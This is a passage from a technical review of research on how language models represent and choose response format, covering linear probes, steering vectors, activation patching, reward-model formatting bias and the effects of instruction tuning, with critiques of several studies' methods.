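Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three types of probe. Each finds a direction $\theta$ in the activations and classifies a prompt by how far its activation lies along $\theta$. Let $\mu_+$ be the average activation when the system prompt wins, $\mu_-$ the average when the user wins, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how activations vary and correlate within each group.

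The *difference in means* joins the two averages:

$$\theta_{\text{DiM}} = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The *mass-mean* probe corrects for variation within the groups, which gives less weight to noisy directions:

$$\theta_{\text{MM}} = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

*Logistic regression* finds $\theta$ by minimising the same penalised loss as the format probe described earlier, here with two outcomes.

On Llama, the difference in means peaked at 0.81 balanced accuracy, logistic regression at 0.92 and the mass-mean probe at 0.97.

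The directions had little in common. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Its absolute value, averaged over layers, was 0.30 between the mass-mean and logistic regression probes, 0.07 between the logistic regression probe and the difference in means, and 0.02 between the difference in means and the mass-mean probe. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.01.

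For example, suppose only two numbers in the activation matter. The first is 10 higher on average when the system prompt wins, but has a standard deviation of 20 within each group. The second is only 1 higher, but its standard deviation is 0.5. The difference in means is $(10, 1)$, which points almost entirely along the first number. If the two numbers vary independently, the mass-mean direction is $(10/400,\ 1/0.25) = (0.025,\ 4)$, which points almost entirely along the second. The cosine between the two directions is 0.11. With normally distributed noise, the difference in means classifies 60% of cases correctly and the mass-mean direction 85%.

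Probes with the same accuracy can also point in different directions. If a model stores two copies of a useful number, one probe can read the first copy and another the second. Their predictions will be identical even though their directions are at right angles.

This matters for steering because the best number to read may be a poor one to change. In the example, the second number barely varies, so adding 5 to it would shift it by ten standard deviations and produce an activation unlike any the model normally has.

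### Steering towards the system prompt

The team tested this on Llama with four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and starting with "Hello" or "Greetings". At each step of generation, they replaced the activation $h$ at layer 12 with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Each setting produced 768 responses. They counted only coherent ones, because in one setting 27.6% of responses appeared to follow the system prompt even though 98.3% of all responses in that setting were repetition loops.

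| Direction added | Strength | Share following the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.132 |
| Logistic probe for JSON or plain text | 5 | 0.113 |
| Logistic probe for bullets or numbers | 5 | 0.248 |
| Average of the four logistic probes | 5 | 0.395 |
| Average of the four logistic probes | 7 | 0.530 |
| Mass-mean probe | Best result | 0.156 |

The mass-mean direction, which separated the outcomes best at layer 12, also caused refusals and repetition. Averaging the four logistic probes may work better because it cancels whatever is specific to JSON or to verb tense and keeps what the conflicts share.

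In the list tests, at the highest setting, the model followed the system prompt over the competing instruction 97% of the time when the system prompt specified bullets and more than 65% of the time when it specified numbers. The same vector therefore produced more bullets in one case and more numbers in the other, so it can't simply be a direction for bullets. The results fit better with the idea that the vector affects which instruction the model follows.

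JSON fits this idea less well. Steering raised compliance to 85% when the system prompt specified plain English, but had almost no effect when it specified JSON. The paper's opening illustration shows a steered model producing valid JSON, although steering seems to have mostly failed in that case. The results for tense are similarly one-sided. The 95% success rate for the present tense may also be too high, because the checking program can count future tense as present.

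### Is a demanded list the same as a chosen one?

A model may write a list because the system prompt asks for one or because the question leads it to choose one. If the end-of-prompt activations represent "list" the same way in both cases, a probe trained on one case should work on the other. No study appears to have tested this for format, but work on short-answer tasks has compared different ways of asking for the same thing.

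Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared instructions with examples. A model can learn to name capital cities from the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" or from example pairs such as Japan and Tokyo. For each method, the team recorded every attention head's average output at the last token of the prompt. They inserted these averages, one head at a time, into prompts that gave no useful information about the task, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. They then added the average outputs of the 20 most helpful heads to form a *function vector* for each task.

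Adding an instruction's function vector to a prompt without instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The instruction and example vectors mostly came from different attention heads. Of the 20 heads used for each type of vector, seven were the same in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. That overlap is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, though adding one vector twice did about as well in some cases.

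The two methods seem to use partly overlapping mechanisms. The mechanisms behind a requested list and a freely chosen one could differ more, because the prompt for a freely chosen list contains neither an instruction nor an example. They could also differ less at the end of the prompt, where separate heads may write similar information into the residual stream. Davidson and colleagues note that their method can't rule out a common representation.

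Timing is another reason to expect a difference. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model processes an instruction before it reads the query that follows. They tested OLMo-2 models on pairs of tasks with the same query, such as giving the antonym or the comparative form of an adjective. They then copied the activation at the instruction's final punctuation mark onto a filler token in a prompt that contained only the query, a technique called activation patching. The correct answer moved up the model's ranking of next tokens, so the model had stored useful information about the instruction before it saw the query.

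A system prompt also comes before the question, so a model could represent "use bullets" by the end of the system turn. Without such an instruction, it can't choose a list until it has read at least part of the question. If the two cases share a representation, that representation has to form later, perhaps at the end of the prompt.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues could also tell their tasks apart with a linear probe, which was over 98% accurate on reworded instructions. Words such as "antonym" may have made this easy. Their other main finding, which is more relevant to designing a format study, is that pasting activations from two layers together often helped by more than the sum of the gains from pasting each alone. A test that changes one layer at a time can therefore miss information that the model uses. By tracing attention, they also found that different instructions led to similar activity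 in early layers and different activity in later ones. They conclude that the stored instruction selects which later computations the model runs.

One instruction in the study asks whether an animal can fly and then adds that the answer should be "yes" or "no". More of the traced connections to the answer came from the full stop after the first sentence than from anywhere else, and the pattern of active heads was quite different at the second full stop. This might mean that the model handles the task and the form of the answer separately, but it is a single example.

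### Training without a system prompt, testing with one

The direct test is to train a format probe on the model's free choices of format without a system prompt, then apply it unchanged when a system prompt is present. The probe's training data contains no prompts that demand a list, so it can't have learned to detect the word "bulleted". Researchers would sample new responses under each system prompt, since the format shares measured without one no longer apply.

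A good set of system prompts would include:

- a neutral instruction about something else, such as spelling
- a request for bullet points
- an instruction never to use bullet points
- a voice assistant or persona with no mention of format

If the probe has found a shared signal for lists, its list score should rise when the system prompt asks for bullets and fall when it forbids them. The two instructions have nearly the same words, so a score that rises for both probably responds to the topic of bullets. A probe study should also control for tone. *Story Imprinting* has sarcastic personas with and without numbered lists, and a similar design could keep the tone fixed while the format changes.

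The probe may fail even if the model still represents lists. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) studied how the activation at the last prompt token changes when the same text follows a different instruction, for example one about topic instead of emotion. They fitted increasingly flexible maps from the activations under one instruction to those under the other. The kind of change each map describes would affect a probe differently.

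The simplest map adds the same vector $b$ to every activation. For a probe with weights $w$ and constant $c$,

$$w^\top(h + b) + c = (w^\top h + c) + w^\top b$$

so every question's score moves by the same amount. The probe still ranks questions correctly from least to most likely to get a list, but its accuracy can collapse because the cut-off is now in the wrong place. Refitting the constant on a few new examples fixes this. A rotation is more serious, because the probe's weights no longer point in the right direction. A probe trained afresh would still do just as well. A general linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which may make the signal easier or harder to find.

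Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that shifts and rotations with uniform scaling explained much of the change in activations, but only general linear maps came close to reproducing how the texts were grouped under the new instruction. These maps also brought the model's answers closer to those it gave under that instruction. The changes were small in early layers and grew with depth, so a probe trained on a middle layer may transfer better than one trained near the end. But their instructions changed the whole task, and a request for a conversational tone may change the activations less.

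Researchers should report results for the unchanged probe, the same probe with a new constant, and a probe retrained under each system prompt. If only the retrained probe works, format is still readable, but not in the same way. If a system prompt makes every response a list, researchers can't check whether the probe ranks questions correctly, only whether its scores rise.

A finer test could use system prompts that make lists gradually more likely, and compare the probe's score with how often the model writes lists. *Neural Transparency* (2025) did something similar for personality, using system prompts written at five levels of each trait. Scores along directions in the activations rose roughly in line with the level.

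The baseline is the formula from the start of this section, with one number for each question and one for each system prompt. It predicts that lists become rarer under a voice prompt and that the kettle question still gets more lists than the limescale question. A probe would improve on this baseline if it predicted the exceptions, such as a voice prompt that removes nearly all tables but doesn't change how recipe steps are formatted.

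One can also run the test in reverse by training on demanded formats and testing on freely chosen ones. This would take fewer resources, but Merzouk and colleagues' results on length suggest it is less likely to work.

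## What does instruction tuning add?

Instruction tuning clearly changes how often each format appears, since base models mostly write plain text. Its effect on the model's activations at the end of the prompt is less clear. The tuned model may compute something about format there that its base model does not. Or the base model's activations may already separate questions that suit a list from questions that suit prose, and tuning may only cause the output to reflect that difference.

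### Why tuning should favour lists

Tuning usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model on example conversations and makes it more likely to write responses like those in the examples. If nine in ten of the example answers to how-to questions use numbered steps, a model that fits the examples perfectly will use them nine times in ten when answering such questions.

Developers often follow this with training against a *reward model*, a separate network that scores responses and has learned from choices between pairs of answers. The chat model trains to write responses with high scores $r(x, y)$, while a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to where it started. The best it can do under this penalty is

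$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Suppose list and prose answers to a question are equally good, but the reward model gives every list $\Delta$ extra points. The log-odds of a list then rise by $\Delta/\beta$ at the optimum. With $\Delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a model that wrote lists half the time would write them 88% of the time. In practice, training doesn't fully reach this optimum, but a modest bias in the scores could still produce a strong commitment to lists.

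Reward models do have such a bias. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, measured it in six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. They used a benchmark in which the reward model has to score a correct answer above a wrong one, and then tried to remove the bias without retraining. These are the averages over the six models:

| Which answer has the richer formatting | Correct choices before | Correct choices after |
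|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

To find where the bias comes from, the team used *sparse autoencoders*, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few *features* from a large dictionary, many of which researchers can match to something in the text. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in Markdown and a copy of each with the markup removed. For each pair $i$ and feature $j$, the team computed

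$$d_{ij} = \bar z_j(\text{Markdown}_i) - \bar z_j(\text{plain}_i)$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the feature's average activation over the tokens. They ranked features by the average of $d_{ij}$ divided by a measure of how much it varied between pairs, after rescaling both. This favours features that respond to markup strongly and consistently. They then set the top ten to zero while the reward model read each answer, and rebuilt the activations from the features that were left.

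Suppressing ten features raised accuracy by 7.3 points when the wrong answer had the better formatting and lowered it by 5.1 points when the correct one did. A weaker bias would produce both changes. The paper's claim that suppression "eliminates format-based differences" is too strong, because the gap between the first and last rows of the table fell from 41.9 points to 29.5, leaving about 70% of it. Some of the remaining gap may come from other differences in style, such as length.

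A cruder method, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain activations, cut overall accuracy to between 48% and 60%, close to chance. In two of the models it reversed the bias, so they usually preferred the plainer answer even when it was wrong.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, and several of those features respond to list markers, headings and code blocks. The base model can therefore already recognise Markdown, and the preference for it comes later. Two of the reward models can be roughly compared, because they belong to the same suite but started from different versions of Llama. The gap between the easiest and hardest comparisons was 34.5 points for the one that started from the base model and 46.9 for the one that started from the tuned model. Training on preferences seems to be enough to create the bias, and earlier tuning may add to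 it, although one pair of models can't establish that.

Most of the features were in layers 1 to 3 and responded to markers already in the text, so they don't show where a chat model might represent a list it hasn't written yet. The team also didn't train a chat model against the corrected scores to see whether it wrote fewer lists.

### How a ban on commas removes a list

*One Token Away from Collapse* looks at what tuned models do when the prompt rules out part of their usual style. The team wrote 40 questions, such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms", and added one of eight bans to each. GPT-4o then compared each answer with one written without the ban and scored both for comprehensiveness. The table gives the percentage change in the score:

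| Ban | Llama-3.1-8B tuned | Qwen2.5-7B tuned | Mistral-7B tuned | Llama base | Qwen base | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | −31 | −71 | −24 | −18 | −2 | −8 |
| Colons | −28 | −44 | −17 | −9 | +4 | −11 |
| Semicolons | −26 | −41 | −13 | −20 | +7 | −10 |
| Lists | −17 | −18 | −3 | +12 | +16 | −6 |
| The word "the" | −24 | −51 | −20 | −23 | +5 | −24 |
| "However", "therefore" and similar | −22 | −36 | −16 | −3 | −6 | +1 |
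| Commas and colons | −32 | −71 | −35 | −14 | +6 | −15 |
| Commas and lists | −27 | −51 | −11 | +17 | +28 | −16 |
| All eight | −26 | −48 | −17 | −8 | +7 | −11 |

Four more tuned models, including GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, lost between 31% and 38% overall. Ten human raters, who didn't know which answers came from prompts with a ban, found drops of 27%, 47% and 17% for the three tuned models in the table.

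The bans also changed format. When the prompt banned commas, Llama's average answer shrank from 685 tokens to 297. Its score for the presence of bold text, headings, code blocks and bullets, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 2.3 to 0.4. When the prompt banned "the", Qwen explained vaccines in a single 55-word paragraph instead of seven numbered steps totaling 402 words. Like the voice prompts discussed earlier, these bans don't mention lists.

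The paper's explanation is that tuning teaches a small set of response templates, and that banning any common token blocks them. The results for lists don't fit this very well. Banning lists blocks a list template more directly than banning commas does, yet each of the three tuned models lost less under the list ban than under any other. Adding the list ban to the comma ban reduced the loss by 4 points for Llama, 20 for Qwen and 13 for Mistral.

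The wording of the bans probably explains this. The comma ban only forbids commas, while the list ban also includes the instruction "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", and asking for paragraphs encourages a fuller answer. Because the list ban also requests a format, its results show tuned models' ability to write prose on demand.

The tuned models may write prose better than the paper suggests. For eight of the questions, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and checked which ones also appeared in the answer written under the list ban. Averaged over the three tuned models, the answers under the ban were 89% as long as the originals but kept only 58% of the claims. The team treats this as clear evidence that the answers lost content rather than padding.

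But every answer is a random sample, so two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ in some of their claims. The paper doesn't report how much they would overlap. In its full results, no model kept more than 62% of the claims under any ban. Mistral's prose answers were 5% longer than its originals but matched only 59% of their claims. Llama kept 59% under the list ban, with answers 92% as long as the originals, and 55% under the comma ban, with answers 52% as long. If length matters so little, a second unrestricted answer may match only about 60% of the claims. The new answers may also add claims, which this method doesn't count.

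### Is the shorter answer a failure of planning?

The team argues that the models can write full answers under a ban but plan short ones. To show this, they had each model answer ten questions freely and then rewrite its answer without commas, or without "the". These are the shares of the original length that the answers kept:

| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
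| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

The rewritten vaccine answer kept its seven steps and ran to 323 words, so Qwen could write at length without "the". It is less clear whether Qwen failed to plan, because the rewriting prompt included a complete answer and an instruction to keep it comprehensive, and the single prompt had neither. A single prompt with the same instruction would be a fairer comparison. The team didn't repeat the test for the list ban.

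They also compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without a ban, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Across five questions and two bans, the divergence averaged 0.46 to 0.54 for the first three tokens and 0.78 to 0.98 for the next seven. They conclude that models commit to a different strategy within one to three tokens.

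The first token is good evidence of an early difference, because at that point only the prompts differ. Later tokens are weaker evidence, because once two answers contain different words, their next-token probabilities will differ even if both are lists. Two samples from the same prompt would also diverge, and the paper doesn't measure by how much. Resampling the rest of the answer from each token would show whether the format had become fixed by that point.

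A related test banned only stock openings such as "Certainly!" and told the model to start with its first substantive sentence. Qwen's answers fell from 448 words to 113. The paper suggests that the opening triggers a long, structured template. The model could also have treated the instruction as a request for a brief answer. To distinguish these explanations, one could leave the prompt unchanged and block the opening words in software.

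### What the length probe may have learned

The most direct evidence about the end of the prompt comes from probes for response length. The team used the 40 questions in three versions (no ban, no commas and no "the"), which made 120 prompts. They recorded the activation of the last token at five layers and fitted ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They scored it by five-fold cross-validation, using

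$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (\ell_i - \hat \ell_i)^2}{\sum_i (\ell_i - \bar \ell)^2}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the true length, $\hat \ell_i$ the predicted length and $\bar \ell$ the average length. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative score is worse than that. The best scores for five tuned models ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. For two base models, every layer gave a negative score, and the best were −0.59 for Qwen and −4.04 for Llama. The team concludes that tuning introduces the signal.

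However, two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and the bans made answers much shorter. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the ban and predicting the average length for that version, without any information about the question. To see how well, suppose that lengths within each version have a standard deviation of 20% of the version's average, and take the reductions in length from the ten-question rewriting test:

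| Model | Length kept without commas, without "the" | $R^2$ from knowing only the ban | $R^2$ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9%, 16% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51%, 46% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 46%, 57% | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The exact match in the first two rows is partly luck, since 20% is a guess, and Mistral's lengths would have to vary by about 32% to match its score. But the calculation shows that scores of this size are possible even if the model hasn't planned anything. The results by layer also fit this explanation, since Qwen's score was already 0.77 at the first layer the team probed, where the model has done little more than identify the words in the prompt.

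The team chose to predict length because the bans would make the prompts trivial to classify. Length has the same problem whenever the bans largely determine it. A better test would fit and score the probe only on prompts without a ban, or first subtract each version's average length.

Cross-validation may have raised the scores further. Each question appeared three times, and the paper doesn't specify whether all three versions stayed in the same fold. If they didn't, the probe could have been trained on "Explain gradient descent" with a ban on commas and then tested on the same question with a ban on "the".

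The paper also reports that models with larger losses had higher $R^2$, with a correlation of 0.92. With only five models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.99. The correlation would also appear if the probes detected only the bans, because a ban that shortens answers more also explains more of the variation in length.

### Why the base models scored below zero

The base-model probes had only 30 prompts each, leaving 24 for training in each fold, while the activations had several thousand dimensions. Small samples often cause negative scores, though the team says these scores are unambiguous regardless of sample size. A probe that finds no signal will predict close to the average and score around zero if its penalty is strong enough. Llama's score of −4.04 means its squared errors were five times as large as those from guessing the average. This suggests that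 the regression fitted noise, and it doesn't show that the activations lacked information about length.

Even a well-fitted probe might have scored poorly on the base models. The bans had smaller and less consistent effects on these models, so detecting a ban would have helped less. Base models also don't reliably stop at the end of an answer, and when a text runs on until it reaches a limit, its length has little to do with the question.

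The behavioural gap between base and tuned models is better supported, but it varies widely across models. Tuning increased the average loss by 55 points for Qwen, 18 for Llama and only 6 for Mistral, whose base model lost comprehensiveness under seven of the eight bans. The base models started from scores of about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned ones, so their scores had less room to fall. They may also have ignored some bans, which would leave their answers unchanged. The paper's table of how often models obeyed the bans covers only the tuned Llama and Qwen models.

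Two base models seemed to improve under the list ban. The judge preferred the unrestricted answer in 38% of Llama's pairs and 35% of Qwen's, but with 40 pairs each, neither result is clearly different from an even split. Under the combined ban on commas and lists, the shares fell to 30% and 25%, which is stronger evidence of improvement. The team suggests that such bans turn a base model's rambling into focused prose. The instruction to write paragraphs may also help by making it clearer that an essay should follow.

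By contrast, Dong and colleagues found that their probes' predictions of response length correlated with the true lengths in base models, though more weakly than in tuned ones. They conclude that fine-tuning has to reinforce a model's information about the structure of its response, while information about the content develops largely in pre-training.

Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement, and the most important is probably the prompt. Dong and colleagues gave the base models example questions and answers, each with a marker at the end, so the models had a pattern to follow and a clear place to stop. *One Token Away from Collapse* describes its base-model experiment as identical to the one on tuned models. Dong and colleagues also used general chat requests, whose answers vary more in length than explanations of gradient descent and photosynthesis do.

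The studies also measured success differently. Suppose three responses have 100, 200 and 300 tokens and a probe predicts 500, 600 and 700. The correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is −23. A probe that ranks responses correctly can therefore score well in one study and badly in the other.

A base model may not answer a question at all without examples in its prompt, but if given examples, it will probably copy their format. The two examples in Dong and colleagues' length prompt both begin as prose, which would discourage lists. A study of format would need examples of both lists and prose, in a random order, and even then the base model's choice of format would be less free than a tuned model's.

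### What changes inside the model?

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared activations before and after training Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, school maths, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. On the same text, the two sets of activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Their sparse-autoencoder features changed much more. In layer 22 of 26, feature similarity was 0.56 for the sentence task and about 0.71 for maths and refusals.

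To see which features had changed, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, pushed the original activations along them, and recorded which features switched on or off. GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the features into seven categories, one of which, "Structure", covers bullet points, Markdown and JSON:

| Training task | Structure features, layer 7 | Structure features, layer 22 |
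|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| School maths | 1 of 10 | 4 of 20 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 5 of 30 | 3 of 10 |
| Calling tools | 0 of 10 | 7 of 50 |

It is interesting that layout features changed at all, since training on sentence pairs has no obvious connection with bullet points. But the method determined the totals by keeping the ten features that switched most often for each unusual direction. Across all tasks, 25 of the 150 features were for layout, and we can't tell whether 17% is high without knowing how common such features are in the dictionary. More importantly, the starting model was already instruction-tuned, so although the study shows that narrow training disturbs layout features, it can't show what instruction tuning first added.

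*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) provides a better comparison for that purpose, using the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B. Nainani, Watts and colleagues counted a model as planning a word if an earlier feature promoted it, and suppressing that feature changed the text in between and stopped the word from appearing. For example, when the tuned model wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, it was already promoting the "1" in `x[1]` several tokens before writing it.

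They examined 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model could solve and were able to classify 24. The tuned model planned in 13 of these and improvised in 11. The base model solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In one task it failed, which required a formula for tetrahedral numbers, the base model promoted both the correct "2" and a "-" that led to a wrong formula. When they suppressed the "-" features, it wrote the correct formula. They conclude that tuning refines planning that already exists, partly by choosing between competing plans.

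The evidence is weak because the tuned model solved every task by design, and the planned tasks may have been harder. Still, it suggests a plausible explanation of how tuning affects format. At the end of a prompt, a base model might promote both a list and prose, and tuning might suppress one of them.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also found that base models can look a short way ahead. It tested whether Qwen3 models choose "a" or "an", or "is" or "are", to fit a word they haven't written yet. The base models did slightly better on the articles, but the tuned models did much better on the verbs. The test covers a much shorter span than the format of a whole response, but the result weakens the case that looking ahead begins with tuning.

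### Making a base model act as an assistant

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a LessWrong post, describes an experiment that left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base unchanged and trained only steering vectors added to its activations. The training used between 100 and 20,000 example conversations. One vector for each of the 36 layers gave about 92,000 numbers to train, and three per layer gave about 276,000, compared with the model's four billion weights.

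Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the results on 25 tasks for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether the model ended its turn properly. In the best runs, the steered base model came close to the official tuned version. It mainly had trouble ending its turns. With vectors trained on 1,250 conversations, it typically got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages as well. Two of the eleven runs produced gibberish, and the author warns that the grades didn't always match how the model seemed in use.

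The design helps us think about format because each vector is the same for every question. A vector can make lists more likely in general, but it holds no information about whether the user asked about descaling a kettle or about free will. If the steered model wrote steps for the first question and prose for the second, the frozen base model would have to be distinguishing between them. The author didn't measure format, so we don't know whether the steered model varies it in this way.

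Even a positive result wouldn't show that ordinary text is enough to teach a model when to use a list. A recent base model was probably pre-trained on many chat transcripts and Markdown documents, so it may have learned the formatting habits of tuned assistants from their output.

### Created or sharpened?

The two readings make different predictions about behaviour. Let $a_x$ be the log-odds that a base model answers question $x$ with a list when its prompt leads it to answer as an assistant. The tuned model's log-odds can then be written as

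$$k\,a_x + b + c_x$$

Here $b$ is a general push towards lists, $k$ measures how strongly the tuned model follows the base model's preferences, and $c_x$ is whatever the base model's preferences can't predict. If tuning mainly sharpens an existing tendency, $k$ should be above 1 and $c_x$ small. If tuning creates the choice, $c_x$ should account for most of the differences between questions. Sampling both models on the same questions would be enough to estimate these quantities without probes.

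On present evidence, instruction tuning seems more likely to sharpen a base model's existing choices of format than to create new ones. Dong and colleagues found some length signal in base models, the Gemma experiments showed planning in one, and a few vectors were enough to bring out assistant behaviour. The main evidence for creation is the negative $R^2$ scores, which the small sample and the bans could explain. But none of these experiments measured a free choice of format. Tuning may also sharpen some choices and create others, since base models have seen many recipes with numbered steps but probably far fewer personal questions with bulleted answers.

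Probe scores alone can't show what instruction tuning adds, because tuning also changes the behaviour being predicted. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of question. The base model uses lists for 10% of the first kind and 2% of the second, while the tuned model uses them for 95% and 20%. A probe that identifies the kind of question perfectly in both models, and guesses "list" only for the first kind, would have a balanced accuracy of 68% on the base model and 88% on the tuned one. The whole improvement would come from the tuned model's more consistent behaviour.

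## Does the model use what the probe reads?

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict tokens several steps ahead, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead to write them. Two kinds of intervention can test whether the model uses a format signal.

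### Steering and patching

Several of the experiments described earlier *steered* a model by adding a vector to its activations. For format, this would work as follows:

1. Record activations for prompts that lead to lists and prompts that lead to prose, at one token and layer.
2. Take the difference in means between the two groups, or the weights of a probe, and scale it to length 1. Call this direction $u$.
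3. Run the model on a new prompt and replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha u$.
4. Sample many responses at several strengths $\alpha$, including negative ones, and count the lists.

Researchers could also use *activation patching*, as Ma and Rui did for rhymes. They would run the model on "How do I descale a kettle?", which usually leads to steps, and save the activation $h_s$ at the last token of the template. They would then run it on "How does descaling a kettle work?", which usually leads to prose, and put $h_s$ in place of the activation at the same token and layer. The effect on format is

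$$E = p(\text{list} \mid x, \text{do}(h \leftarrow h_s)) - p(\text{list} \mid x)$$

where "do" means that the researcher set the activation rather than observed it. Suppose the first question gets a list 95% of the time and the second 10%, and that patching raises the second figure to 61%. Then $E$ is 0.51, which is 60% of the difference between the two questions.

Patching a whole activation also moves information about the topic and the first word of the response. To test only what the probe reads, one can copy just the part of the activation that lies along $u$:

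$$h' = h + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h)\,u$$

If patching the whole activation changes the format but patching only its component along the probe's direction doesn't, the model uses something at that token other than that direction.

The choice of layer to patch also matters, because no later token attends to the output of the last layer, so a patch there can directly change only the first word. The format may still change because the new first word leads to a list. Researchers can check for this by supplying the same opening words in the patched and unpatched runs. If the patched run still produces more lists, the patch must have worked through something besides the opening.

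### What a convincing result needs

Researchers need to test both adding and removing the direction. If adding it turns prose into a list, the direction is enough to produce one, but the model may not rely on it when it writes lists by default. To check, they have to remove the direction from the model's activations on prompts that normally lead to lists and see whether the lists disappear.

Steered answers must also keep their content, so an answer about the kettle should still mention vinegar, boiling and rinsing. A Markdown parser counts forty hyphens on separate lines as a list, but such a response only shows that the intervention broke the model.

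Adding random directions of the same length at the same token and layer should not change the format. This control matters because any large disturbance might make answers shorter or simpler and so reduce the number of lists. It requires several random directions, since a single one could have an unusual effect by chance. A stricter control uses a vector for an unrelated instruction, such as answering in German, because it resembles the changes that real prompts cause.

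To test whether the model uses the activation at the end of the prompt, researchers should change the activation only at the prompt's last token. If they keep adding the vector while the model writes, they can produce a list even if the end-of-prompt activation plays no part in the model's choice.

### Steering towards requested formats

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) appear to have run the first systematic test on format instructions, in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check. The paper's "format" instructions include bullet lists, JSON and numbered sections, but also lower-case letters, quotation marks, a ban on commas and answers in a named language.

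GPT-4o removed the instructions from the benchmark's prompts and added new ones, which gave about 450 examples per instruction. For each pair of prompts with and without an instruction, the team took the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last input token. At each layer, the average difference, scaled to length 1, gave the direction $u$ for that instruction.

To set the strength, they computed $\bar z$, the average of $u^\top h$ over prompts that contained the instruction. They then steered with

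$$\tilde h = h + (\bar z - u^\top h)\,u$$

so that $u^\top \tilde h = \bar z$ at every token. This is the same as the narrow form of patching above, with an average in place of a single source prompt. If prompts that ask for bullets average 12 along $u$ and the kettle question has a value of 3, the method adds 9. If a later token has a value of 14, it subtracts 2.

The team steered at a single layer, chosen separately for each instruction and model using eight validation prompts per instruction. They excluded layers where steering produced very repetitive text, as measured with the small model GPT-2, and from the rest picked the one with the highest accuracy. If no layer did better than the unsteered model, they didn't steer.

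On prompts without the instruction, the four models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time. Steering raised this to about 30%, according to the paper's text, though a later paper gives the original result for Mistral 7B as 14%. When the prompt contained the instruction, accuracy was between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering clearly improved it in two of the four models.

These averages include weak results for some of the formats that matter here. When the prompt didn't include the instruction, the selection procedure found a useful layer for bullet lists in all four models, for JSON only in Mistral, and for numbered sections in none. Instructions about capital letters were among those with the largest gains. In two models, steering alone produced the right case more often than asking for it in the prompt did.

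The bullet-list score is also hard to interpret, because each instruction specifies an exact number of bullets, and a vector averaged over requests for three, six and other numbers can't convey the right one. If the original instruction was for six bullets, a steered model that switches from prose to five still fails, so the score may miss many changes of format.

### A list without a plan

Even if steering reliably produced bullets, it might do so by making the bullet marker more likely. Stolfo and colleagues multiplied their steering vectors by the matrix that turns activations into token scores. In Phi-3, a bullet-list vector most strongly promoted tokens such as "•" and "*", and the JSON vector promoted brackets and the word "json". They take this as a sign that the vectors capture the right instructions.

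It also suggests a simple way for steering to work. Suppose a bullet has a 2% chance of starting each new line. Steering that adds 5 to its log-odds raises that chance to 75%. In the middle of a sentence, where the chance might be one in a million, the same steering raises it to only about 0.015%. The model would start writing bullets at line breaks, and the rest of the text would look normal. Steering could work this way even if the model had not represented "list" at the end of the prompt.

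The team added the vector at every token, including those in the response, so their experiment can't rule this out. They also don't report a test with random directions.

Steering usually lowered average content quality slightly, by about as much as adding the instruction to the prompt did. GPT-4o graded the responses using up to five yes-or-no questions that it wrote about each prompt. Some individual responses became much worse. When asked how the thirteen colonies differed from other British colonies in North America, the unsteered model explained the differences in numbered points. The steered model listed ten colonies by name, then filled the remaining places with Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi. The quality score fell from 0.8 to 0.

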